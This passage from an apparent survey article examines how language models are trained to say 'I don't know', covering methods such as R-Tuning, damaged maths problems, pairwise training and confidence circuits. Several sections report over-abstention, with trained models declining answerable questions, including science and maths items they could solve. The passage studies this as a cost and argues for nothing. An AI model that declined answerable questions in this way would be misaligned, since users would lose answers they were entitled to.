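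| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 40.0 / 60.0 / 0 | 77.6 / 22.4 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 |

On NaturalQuestions, R-Tuning reduced errors by about 37 points and correct answers by 14 points. On the science questions, the model declined to answer almost everything, including most of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning on correct answers reduced correct answers there by only four points, so the "I don't know" labels must have caused most of the loss. The model seems to have learned a general habit of declining, which was strongest on an unfamiliar type of question.

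### Labels that conflict or go out of date

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposed two explanations for this over-abstention. The first is that similar questions get opposite labels. A model might know the capital of Chad but not the capital of Niger, so its training data pairs the first question with an answer and the second with "I don't know". Because the model represents the two questions in nearly the same way internally, it can't easily separate them and may learn to decline both.

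The second explanation is that fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer, but the "I don't know" labels still describe the model as it was before. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B only on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. Among exam questions where the model had originally given the right option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%. This figure includes small increases, such as from 10% to 12%, so the share of labels that became wrong may be far lower.

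They fix this by doing the trial fine-tuning first and discarding every "I don't know" example on which the model improved. They then keep only the remaining failed questions where the model's answers were least certain, which leaves fewer similar questions with opposite labels.

Reinforcement learning can avoid stale labels because it scores the model's current answers. Gao and colleagues make this argument for KARL, which uses the latest group of replies to judge whether a question is answerable. Stale labels may explain why a list of previously failed questions didn't improve Wei and colleagues' reward.

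### Using the model's own doubt as the label

An answer key is expensive to produce for a large set of questions. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, replaced it with the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its own answer. For an answer with $m$ tokens, the confidence signal is

$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Suppose one answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and another has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. Their signals are −0.13 and −0.88. If the cut-off lies between these values, the first question keeps the model's own answer as its training target, and the second gets "I'm not sure." Nobody checks whether either answer is right.

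Asaria and colleagues compared this with a version of R-Tuning that uses correctness labels. They trained six small models and tested them on 700 factual questions, choosing the cut-off so that both methods would attempt roughly the same number. The table gives accuracy on attempted questions, with the coverage of the label-free version in the last column:

| Model | No training | With correctness labels | Label-free | Coverage |
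|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29% | 60% | 62% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 79% | 83% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 85% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24% | 68% | 71% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34% | 78% | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 79% | 82% | 19% |

The differences between the two methods are within the margin of error for every model. Fine-tuning each model on its own answers, with no "I'm not sure" examples, changed accuracy by only a few points. Giving extra weight to the low-confidence questions, without teaching the model to abstain, didn't help either.

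Coverage is very low, however. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B got about 56% of the questions right when it answered all of them, and after the label-free training it got about 32% right. It avoided about 1.6 errors for each correct answer it lost. The same calculation gives ratios between 2 and 4 for the other models. Asaria and colleagues report a ratio of roughly 7 to 1, probably because they used a cut-off that lets through more answers.

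The signal also can't flag false facts that the model states with high confidence. Asaria and colleagues found that the model answered 39% of all questions wrongly, including 36% where it stated a false fact with high confidence. These figures must also come from a looser cut-off, since wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions at the coverages in the table. A stricter cut-off withholds more of the errors, but also many correct answers.

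When a wrong answer is confident enough to pass the cut-off, the model is trained to repeat it. Correctness labels would catch these errors in the training set, but the version that used labels was no more accurate at similar coverage. This suggests that the labels did little to help the models recognize confident errors on new questions.

### Damaging a problem that had an answer

Relabelling depends on what a particular model knows. The alternative is to write questions that nobody could answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) introduces Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), a dataset made this way from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems.

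In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers, starting with 1, on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the numbers must run from 1 to 69 and the erased number must be 7. Without the words "starting with 1", three other sets also fit, such as 27 to 44 with 37 erased.

Deleting a needed fact is one of five kinds of damage. The others are:

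- making a fact vague, such as changing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to "the set of some positive integers"
- adding an impossible condition
- asking about something the problem never mentions, such as "the previous angle" when there is only one angle
- removing the question itself.

OpenAI's o3-mini made the edits. It could choose how to damage a problem, or leave it alone if any change would be too obvious, such as a clock showing "25:15". Two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 67% for GPT-4o's. If some of the faulty 13% are still answerable, training on them teaches the model to decline problems it could solve.

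Song and colleagues first measured how ordinary reinforcement learning affects abstention. They trained four models on the original problems with proximal policy optimization, rewarding only correct answers. The share of unanswerable questions the models declined fell sharply, in some cases by more than 80%. Song and colleagues call this drop the "hallucination tax". On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% afterwards.

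They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by damaged versions. A correct answer to an intact problem earned 1 point, as did "I don't know" in reply to a damaged one, and everything else earned 0. SelfAware contains factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. GSM8K and AMC23 are ordinary mathematics tests. Each entry gives the result without and with the damaged problems:

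| Model | UMWP: declined | SelfAware: declined | GSM8K: accuracy | AMC23: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Training on the damaged problems more than reversed the hallucination tax for the three larger models, but their scores fell by two to five points on easy problems and three to eight on harder ones. The smallest model hardly changed when damaged problems made up 10% of the training data, and it declined most unanswerable questions only when that share was 30%.

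The study counts a reply as an abstention only if the model puts the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box. A model that explained what was missing but left the box empty would count as having answered, so the figures may overstate how much the models hallucinated after ordinary training.

The SelfAware result is impressive because the model was trained only on mathematics. But the answerable test questions were all mathematics too, so a model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also decline many ordinary ones.

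### How many unanswerable problems should the training contain?

The reward explains why adding too many damaged problems is risky. Suppose a share $s$ of the training problems are damaged and the model can't tell which. If its chance of solving an intact problem is $q$, answering earns $(1-s)q$ on average and declining earns $s$. Declining is then better whenever

$$q<\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If 10% of the problems are damaged, the model should decline when its chance of solving an intact one is below 11%. The threshold rises to 43% when 30% are damaged. It reaches 100% when 50% are damaged, so a model that can't detect the damage does best by declining everything.

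"I don't know" earns no more than a wrong guess on an intact problem, so a model that detects the damage perfectly gains nothing by declining one. The reward therefore trains a model to find faults in questions, but gives it little incentive to say "I don't know" when it can't solve an intact problem.

When half the training problems were damaged, Llama declined 98% of the unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on the ordinary tests fell from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53% whatever share of the problems was damaged, so the right mixture depends on the model.

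Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, found a larger loss when they used the same data for supervised fine-tuning. They combined about 23,000 unanswerable SUM problems, with worked reasoning from a larger model, and about 57,000 answerable ones. After further reinforcement learning on mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correctly answered 76.7% of the answerable questions in AbstentionBench, compared with 85.2% for a model trained with their own method. When the prompt explicitly invited abstention, the gap widened, with scores of 68.1% and 84.0%. The SUM model did better on a combined score for abstention, but it also declined many more questions that had answers.

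### Teaching a model to compare lines of reasoning

Li and colleagues propose cognitive pairwise training, in which a model learns to judge which of two attempts at a problem has the more reliable reasoning. They hope the model will apply the same standard to its own work, although the training contains no examples of "I don't know".

To build the data, Li and colleagues had three Qwen3 models solve 8,556 mathematics problems several times each. They paired attempts from the same model and from different models, and added pairs in which a small model was right and a larger one wrong, to make it harder to succeed by always preferring the larger model's style. A much larger model, which was also given the correct answer, judged each pair eight times and could prefer either attempt, call both good or call both bad. They kept a pair only if at least five judgments agreed.

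In a later evaluation with the same judge, two models gave wrong answers to a problem about a rotated parabola. One derived the correct equation but made a mistake at the end. The other made an early mistake, gave up on the equation and guessed. The judge preferred the first answer, but a reward based on the final answer would give both the same score.

The model being trained learns to write the judge's short analysis and verdict for about 70,000 pairs. It then goes through ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics. Li and colleagues compared it with a model that had only this ordinary training, and with one whose fine-tuning used about 80,000 ordinary maths solutions to match the amount of data. They measured abstention by F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions declined. Each entry gives F1 on AbstentionBench,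 without a prompt inviting abstention, followed by average accuracy in mathematics:

| Model | Ordinary training | More maths solutions | Pairwise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 60.8 / 67.2% | 64.4 / 65.9% | 66.4 / 69.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 61.7 / 58.4% | 66.3 / 60.0% | 66.8 / 60.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.6 / 54.2% | 67.0 / 54.2% | 64.5 / 55.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 45.4 / 21.6% | 57.4 / 29.9% | 56.5 / 21.8% |

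Pairwise training beat ordinary training on both measures for every model. Compared with the baseline trained on a similar amount of data, it scored higher on abstention for the two larger models and lower for the two smaller ones, so much of the gain in abstention may come from having more training data of any kind. The advantage in mathematics is clearer for the Qwen models.

Pairwise training also made abstention more resistant to reinforcement learning. With ordinary fine-tuning, the mathematics reward lowered F1 by 1.2 to 2.6 points on the Qwen models and by 14.9 on Llama. After pairwise training, the effect on Qwen ranged from a gain of 0.6 to a loss of 0.5, and Llama lost 4.9. These losses are much smaller than the hallucination tax that Song and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and tests. Li and colleagues also had a language model judge unclear replies,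 so an abstention didn't have to match one exact phrase.

### Swapping the supporting document

When a chatbot answers from supplied documents, a researcher can make a question unanswerable without changing its wording. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) did this in *Winning Big with Small Models* for a system that answers questions from a Samsung television manual.

They had Llama-3-8B write 416 questions and answers from 208 sections of the manual, and GPT-4o corrected the answers. They then copied 100 of the questions, replaced the right section with a random one, and had Llama-3 answer again. One question asked how to select Dynamic mode, but the new section was about picture distortion from video compression. Llama-3 replied that it couldn't find anything about selecting Dynamic mode in the section provided. This is more useful than a bare "I don't know" because it shows the user that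 the system understood the question.

Three people rated the answers to 100 test questions, half of which came from online forums and often had no answer in the manual:

| Model | Good answers | Justified "I don't know" | Hallucinations | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no training | 51 | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| Trained on questions written by people | 51 | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Trained on synthetic questions | 56 | 26 | 7 | 11 |
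| Synthetic questions plus 100 swapped passages | 60 | 31 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, no training | 59 | 29 | 9 | 3 |

The synthetic questions reduced hallucinations from 13 to 7. Adding the swapped passages removed only one more, but raised the total of good answers and justified abstentions from 82 to 91. The raters found that the model with swapped passages never said "I don't know" when the manual section had the answer. With only 100 questions, some of these differences may be due to chance. The paper reports a statistically significant improvement over the untrained Llama-3, but not over the model without swapped passages.

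Lewis and colleagues suggest that artificial questions worked better than human ones because a model learns more reliably from familiar text. Llama-3 did about as well when trained on its own questions and answers as when trained on GPT-4o's, with 82 and 78 satisfactory replies respectively. To test the idea, they made two mixtures, each drawn equally from both sets, one with examples that were relatively predictable for Llama-3 and the other with examples that were relatively surprising. The manual supported 91.0% of the claims in answers from the model trained on the predictable mixture, compared with 88.3% for the surprising mixture.

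### Inventing a task that provokes hallucination

Checking a meeting summary for invented details is hard to automate. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) therefore introduced SynTra, which trains a language model on an artificial task that a program can check. They then tested whether the improvement carried over to real summaries.

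The model receives a long list of random names and an instruction such as "List the first 5 names where the first name starts with E". Any name in the reply that isn't on the list is a hallucination. Jones and colleagues used two models, Orca and Vicuna, each with 13 billion parameters. Both kept to the list less than 17% of the time, so the task produced plenty of errors to learn from. The researchers had first tried asking models to reverse the words of a sentence or interleave two sentences. The models did badly, but their mistakes, which were often just the two sentences joined end to end, didn't resemble hallucinations.

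Jones and colleagues trained each model in two ways. The first was to fine-tune all its weights. The second was to keep the weights fixed and train a short sequence of numbers attached to the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's prompt. They expected a general instruction like this to carry over to other tasks better than a change to the whole network. They also tried adding 50,000 ordinary reading questions on which the model had to keep its original output.

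They tested the result on web search questions, meeting summaries and clinical reports. The table shows the average share of replies in which GPT-4 found something unsupported:

| What they trained | Training data | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| System message | Names only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message | Names and ordinary questions | 18.3% | 33.4% |
| All weights | Names only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
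| All weights | Names and ordinary questions | 31.5% | 33.7% |

The best result was on clinical reports, where Orca's hallucination rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. The same training improved Vicuna's average only slightly and made its meeting summaries a little worse. Fine-tuning all the weights gave the best scores on the names task but usually made the models hallucinate more on real tasks.

Jones and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply leaving out details. In Orca's clinical reports, the number of unsupported medical terms (those absent from the doctor's conversation) fell by 19%, while the number of supported terms fell by only 1.4%. After full fine-tuning on names alone, Vicuna used 85% fewer unsupported terms but also 99% fewer supported ones, so its reports contained almost no information.

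### Cues that give synthetic examples away

Part of the trouble was that correct answers to the names task never contain line breaks, so the models learned to avoid them. On real tasks this could make a model write "The items are:" and stop. The ordinary reading questions restored most of the line breaks, and Jones and colleagues think these questions also protect against other accidental cues that nobody has noticed.

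Other synthetic data can have the same weakness. A time of "25:15" marks a problem as damaged before the model does any mathematics. A random page from a manual may be recognizable as irrelevant from its topic alone. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem in GRACE by often using related passages. A model that relies on such cues will do well on more data of the same kind but fail when a real question has a subtler gap.

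One safeguard is to match each unanswerable question as closely as possible to an answerable one. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) notes that benchmarks often include unanswerable questions without answerable counterparts. Its own language puzzles come in pairs that differ by one deleted example, so style and topic can't reveal which puzzle has a solution. Song and colleagues edited real problems but replaced the originals with the damaged versions, so their training data didn't deliberately include both.

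*TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) uses a program to generate word problems whose quantities are linked in a tree, then remove a condition needed for the answer. Because a program removes the condition, the labels shouldn't depend on another model's editing. On the hardest settings, GPT-4o hallucinated an answer 64% of the time and o3-mini 44%. Removing a condition near the middle of the chain of reasoning produced more hallucinations, probably because the gap is less visible.

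A model can reach a correct "I don't know" through faulty reasoning. In the blackboard problem, the model trained on SUM declined to answer on the grounds that infinitely many combinations would fit, but only four do. The reward doesn't penalize this error because it is based only on the final reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write a short explanation of why each of 1,000 SUM problems has no answer. Researchers could compare a model's reasoning with such an explanation to check whether the model found the actual flaw in the problem.

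### Pairing hallucinated translations with faithful ones

Preference training can use pairs of replies to the same prompt, so the prompt gives no clue about which reply is bad. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) applied this to translation in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*. They aimed to make the model translate faithfully, so the data contains no abstentions.

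The bad translations are the model's own. Tang and colleagues had ALMA-7B-R, a translation model, translate 27 million English news sentences into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese. An automatic detector called BLASER rated how closely each translation matched the meaning of the original, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for equivalent. The hallucination score is

$$1-\frac{\text{BLASER}}{5}$$

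and a translation counts as hallucinated at 0.5 or above. A BLASER rating of 2 gives 0.6, which is over the line. Native speakers confirmed serious errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones.

For each bad translation, the same model produced 40 alternatives, and a second program picked the one closest in meaning to the English. If the detector did not flag that alternative, it and the bad translation became a training pair. The 27 million sentences yielded only 16,612 pairs, because this model rarely hallucinates.

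The training used a variant of DPO that also directly raises the probability of the good translation. The table shows the average hallucination rate on 500,000 new sentences per language and a standard automatic measure of translation quality, COMET, where higher is better:

| Training pairs | Hallucination rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127% | 81.8 |
| Hallucination pairs | 0.005% | 80.8 |
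| Hallucination pairs and general quality pairs | 0.005% | 81.6 |

That is a 96% reduction, from about 600 hallucinated translations per language to 24. Adding pairs that the model's developers had originally used to improve quality recovered most of the one-point loss.

The improvement carried over to French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training pairs. The average rate in these languages fell by 89%, from 0.273% to 0.030%, while quality barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.2. French improved least, with its rate falling from 0.399% to 0.077%.

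The training needed both imitation of the good translations and comparison with the bad ones. Imitation alone lowered the hallucination rate only to 0.078%. Using only the comparison raised it to 3.6%, almost entirely because the model began to hallucinate on about 17% of the Russian sentences. The good translations may have become less likely even while the loss fell, which can happen with DPO.

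Accurate labels mattered more than the number of examples. When Tang and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 to collect more pairs, the trained model's hallucination rate was 0.018% instead of 0.005%.

The same detector chose the training pairs and measured the result, which could overstate the improvement, although a separate check for repeated phrases also found one. Repetition was the most common fault before training, appearing in 58% to 86% of the hallucinated translations, depending on the language. A reader would usually notice this repetition, unlike the plausible false statements that most of the other methods target. When Tang and colleagues lowered the test threshold to 0.4 to include milder mismatches, the reduction in hallucinations was 75% instead of 96%.

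## Does a trained model recognise what it does not know, or only learn when to sound unsure?

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may be responding to a gap in its own knowledge, or only to features of the question that went with "I don't know" in training. According to the recognition hypothesis, the network carries an internal sign that an answer is doubtful, and training connects that sign to the decision to decline. According to the cue hypothesis, the model learns that certain topics, names or phrasings call for caution. Both can produce the same score on questions that resemble the training data, but they make different predictions elsewhere:

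| Test | Recognition hypothesis | Cue hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | The model declines mainly what it would get wrong | It declines far too much or far too little |
| Same question in other words | It makes the same decision | Its decision can change with the wording |
| Familiar name, unknown fact | It declines | It answers, because the name is familiar |

Results on subjects outside the training data are mixed. R-Tuning made Llama decline far too many school science questions, but the benefits of TruthRL, RLCR and Wu and colleagues' training carried over at least partly.

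*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests models on questions about a robot's surroundings, gives the clearest case of cue learning. Fine-tuned models scored well at declining unanswerable questions, but their scores barely changed when the researchers shuffled or removed the images. Simple classifiers that saw only the text did just as well. The models had learned which wordings went with abstention and weren't checking the scene.

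### Signals of doubt inside the model

The recognition hypothesis requires a signal of what the model knows that training can use. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true, and found that the larger models' probabilities for "true" could separate right answers from wrong ones. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labelled a question "known" if all of a model's sampled answers were right and "unknown" if all were wrong, and a linear classifier predicted the label accurately from the model's internal activations. Questions with a mix of right and wrong answers, which are the hardest to judge, fit neither label.

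A classifier can find information that the model never uses. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, therefore tested if a model's doubt affects whether it answers. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, first requiring an answer and then adding an option to abstain. The probability GPT-4o assigned to its first answer predicted its later abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the question's wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

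The researchers then changed the confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B using a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence, so the signal does influence the decision to abstain. However, the researchers had sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its probability of abstaining, so steering may also have changed a general tendency to abstain.

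A model can use a doubt signal and still decline the wrong questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and declined 56.6%, so its accuracy on attempted questions rose only to 69.1%. If it got the same attempted questions right both times, it could have correctly answered about 60% of those it declined. The prompt may have caused some of this over-abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

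### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. One contains questions with no definitive answer, and the other two pair questions with passages that sometimes lack the answer.

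Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Some tokens typically open an abstention, such as the beginning of "Don't know". If $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, $\mathcal A$ is the set of abstention-opening tokens and $\mathcal C$ contains all the others, the commit-abstain margin is

$$\Delta=\max_{t\in\mathcal C}z_t-\max_{t\in\mathcal A}z_t$$

If the highest score is 12 for an ordinary token and 9 for an abstention token, the margin is +3 and the model is expected to answer. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

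The margin is a sum of contributions from the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers, which process each token's position separately. To find the contributions that matter, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every component. They first set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards closing in one run and towards opening in another. Components whose gates stayed open in the first run promote commitment, and those whose gates stayed closed in the second promote abstention. Across the networks, these two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of components.

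The components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining. When a model correctly abstained, the margin in favour of answering grew through about the first 80% of the layers and then dropped sharply. When it wrongly answered, the drop came later and was too small to make it abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this account by multiplying the outputs of each kind of component, by up to three times:

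| Components strengthened | Answerable questions wrongly declined | Unanswerable questions wrongly answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Both changes had the expected effect, but the average of the two error rates stayed at about 31%. Strengthening a component moved the threshold for answering without making the models better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

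Removing the commitment components made the models switch from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of questions, and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components therefore carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the models towards answering.

A small classifier that reads the circuit's components separately made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin. This circuit classifier wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions. A classifier reading the same number of randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, at about 69%. On two datasets it hadn't trained on, the circuit classifier beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points.

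This is strong evidence that models hold usable information about whether a question is answerable, but that their answers don't fully reflect it. We can infer little from it about wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, which Nguyen and colleagues didn't study. They also analysed existing models without comparing any model before and after abstention training, so it's unclear whether the circuit is what such training changes.

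### What stated confidence tracks

A signal that controls whether a model abstains might not indicate whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, without telling them that they could later withdraw the answer. Each model then saw its answer again and chose between showing it to a user and replying "I don't know".

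The ratings predicted this choice much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Over 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the difference in AUROC averaged 0.16. For the probability that the model assigned to its answer token, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

There is an innocent explanation for such a difference. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some cut-off, its rating will predict abstention better than correctness even if the rating is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that the token probability could account for. If the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict neither outcome. The table gives median AUROCs for the four models that answered without reasoning first, followed by a classifier trained on the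 activations of one of them, Gemma 4 31B:

| Signal | Predicting whether the answer is right | Predicting whether the model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without what it shares with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without what it shares with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4's activations just after answering | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The remainder of the stated confidence did not predict correctness but still predicted abstention. In Gemma 4, the later decision whether to abstain could be read almost fully before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. The direction in the activations that best predicted correctness was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted abstention, with a cosine of −0.01. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. *When Does a Language Model Commit?*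 (2026) likewise found that a signal present before the answer tracks what the model will say, even when that answer is wrong.

A model's "I'm not sure" can therefore agree with its later abstention even if neither reliably shows whether its answer is right. Still, in every test the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points, so their decisions were at least partly informed.

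The argument is weaker for models that reason before answering. Their token probability is a poor measure of the evidence for an answer, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran also didn't train any models, so the study doesn't show whether a calibration reward could make stated confidence match correctness more closely. RLCR's higher AUROC on unfamiliar subjects suggests that it can, at least partly.

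### Familiar names and changed wording

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", and "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Both are errors, but the model strongly associates Obama with Chicago and has no association between Johnston and Portland. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) used this difference to test what a model's internal signals measure.

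They asked Llama-3-8B to complete 12,293 facts. For each wrong answer, they stopped the network from passing information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the output changed. If the output changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Classifiers that read the model's activations separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.93. For associated errors, the best result was 0.69, and using the answer's probability gave 0.49, no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true.

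They then fine-tuned the model to refuse. The training data contained 1,000 errors of one kind, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers to keep:

| Errors used in training | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused | Correct facts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | – |

After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new ones, so what it learned carried over to unfamiliar names. But it refused associated errors no more often than facts it knew, and training directly on associated errors hardly helped.

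These results fit neither hypothesis exactly. The model seems to respond to an internal state, as the recognition hypothesis says, but that state reflects weak recall rather than falsehood. The model would decline to say where an obscure person was born but still confidently give the wrong birthplace for a famous one. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on sentence completions, with only 200 test items of each kind. Reinforcement learning might do better because it penalizes associated errors directly, but it can teach the model to decline in those cases only if something in the network distinguishes them from correct answers.

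Changes in wording also weaken internal signals. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, negated them, reordered their clauses in unusual ways, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new classifiers on the altered statements, so a drop in performance reflects the model's activations and not just the use of a classifier on text unlike its training data.

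Haller and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations and outputs separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simplest statements. In all the model families and datasets they tested, the separation steadily worsened as the statements became less like ordinary text, even for exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. A model that relied on this signal could therefore change its decision about whether to answer when a user makes a few typos. The study measured the signal but not such decisions, so it didn't directly test this prediction of the cue hypothesis.

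### Four kinds of question to decline

A model may have good reason to decline a question for which no fact is missing from its memory. *AbstentionBench* brings together 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and sorts them into six categories. These fall under four reasons for declining:

| Reason to decline | Category in *AbstentionBench* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Stale information | The winner of an election held after training |
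| Missing information | Underspecified context or intent | The right dose for a dog of unknown weight |
| False premise | False premise | The year Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in literature |
| No settled answer | Unknown answer or subjective question | Whether life exists in other galaxies |

Of the four kinds, only missing knowledge depends on the particular model. Any careful reader can see that the dog's weight isn't given, so a model can decline that question without being aware of what is in its own memory. Success on the other three kinds is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises what it doesn't know. The evidence from the commit-abstain circuit has the same limit, because its three datasets test missing information and unsettled questions.

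Training methods have mostly faced one or two of these kinds:

- **Missing knowledge:** the ternary rewards, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, R-Tuning, and training on label-free doubt signals.
- **Missing information:** damaged maths problems, swapped manual pages, and GRACE's incomplete search results.
- **False premises:** R-Tuning on FalseQA. Some of the damaged maths problems also contain impossible conditions.
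- **No settled answer:** training on damaged maths problems, which carried over to SelfAware. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trained a model with 3 billion parameters on unanswerable questions by reinforcement learning, also improved refusals on SelfAware without training on it.

Li and colleagues' pairwise training is an exception, since they tested it on *AbstentionBench* as a whole.

In 2025, the 20 models tested on *AbstentionBench* were good at recognising some questions with no known answer but did badly on most other kinds. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to Llama's average. Two reasoning models were also compared with the versions they started from, and the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. Giving a model more tokens to reason with improved its accuracy, but its abstention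 stayed the same or got worse. Expressions of doubt often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

Newer models show much the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo-3.1. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that more reasoning made GPT 5.4 less likely to decline impossible robot tasks, and that model size had little effect.

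Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models given unanswerable questions usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but then kept going. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* also concludes that reasoning models can internally recognise an unsolvable problem without saying so. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore penalised reasoning that continued after the model had settled whether something was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the improvement carries over to new kinds of question.

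Models can also mistake a gap in their own knowledge for a false premise in the question. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about items added to the video game Minecraft after a cut-off date. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and therefore gave no protection.

Neither model size nor release date predicted how often a model admitted to not knowing. When the models had no documents to consult, turning on reasoning reduced these admissions in 8 of 13 models, by an average of 14 percentage points. Most of the lost admissions became claims that the item did not exist. When Thakur and colleagues counted such claims as abstentions, their findings about reasoning and release date changed.

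### Tests that could separate the hypotheses

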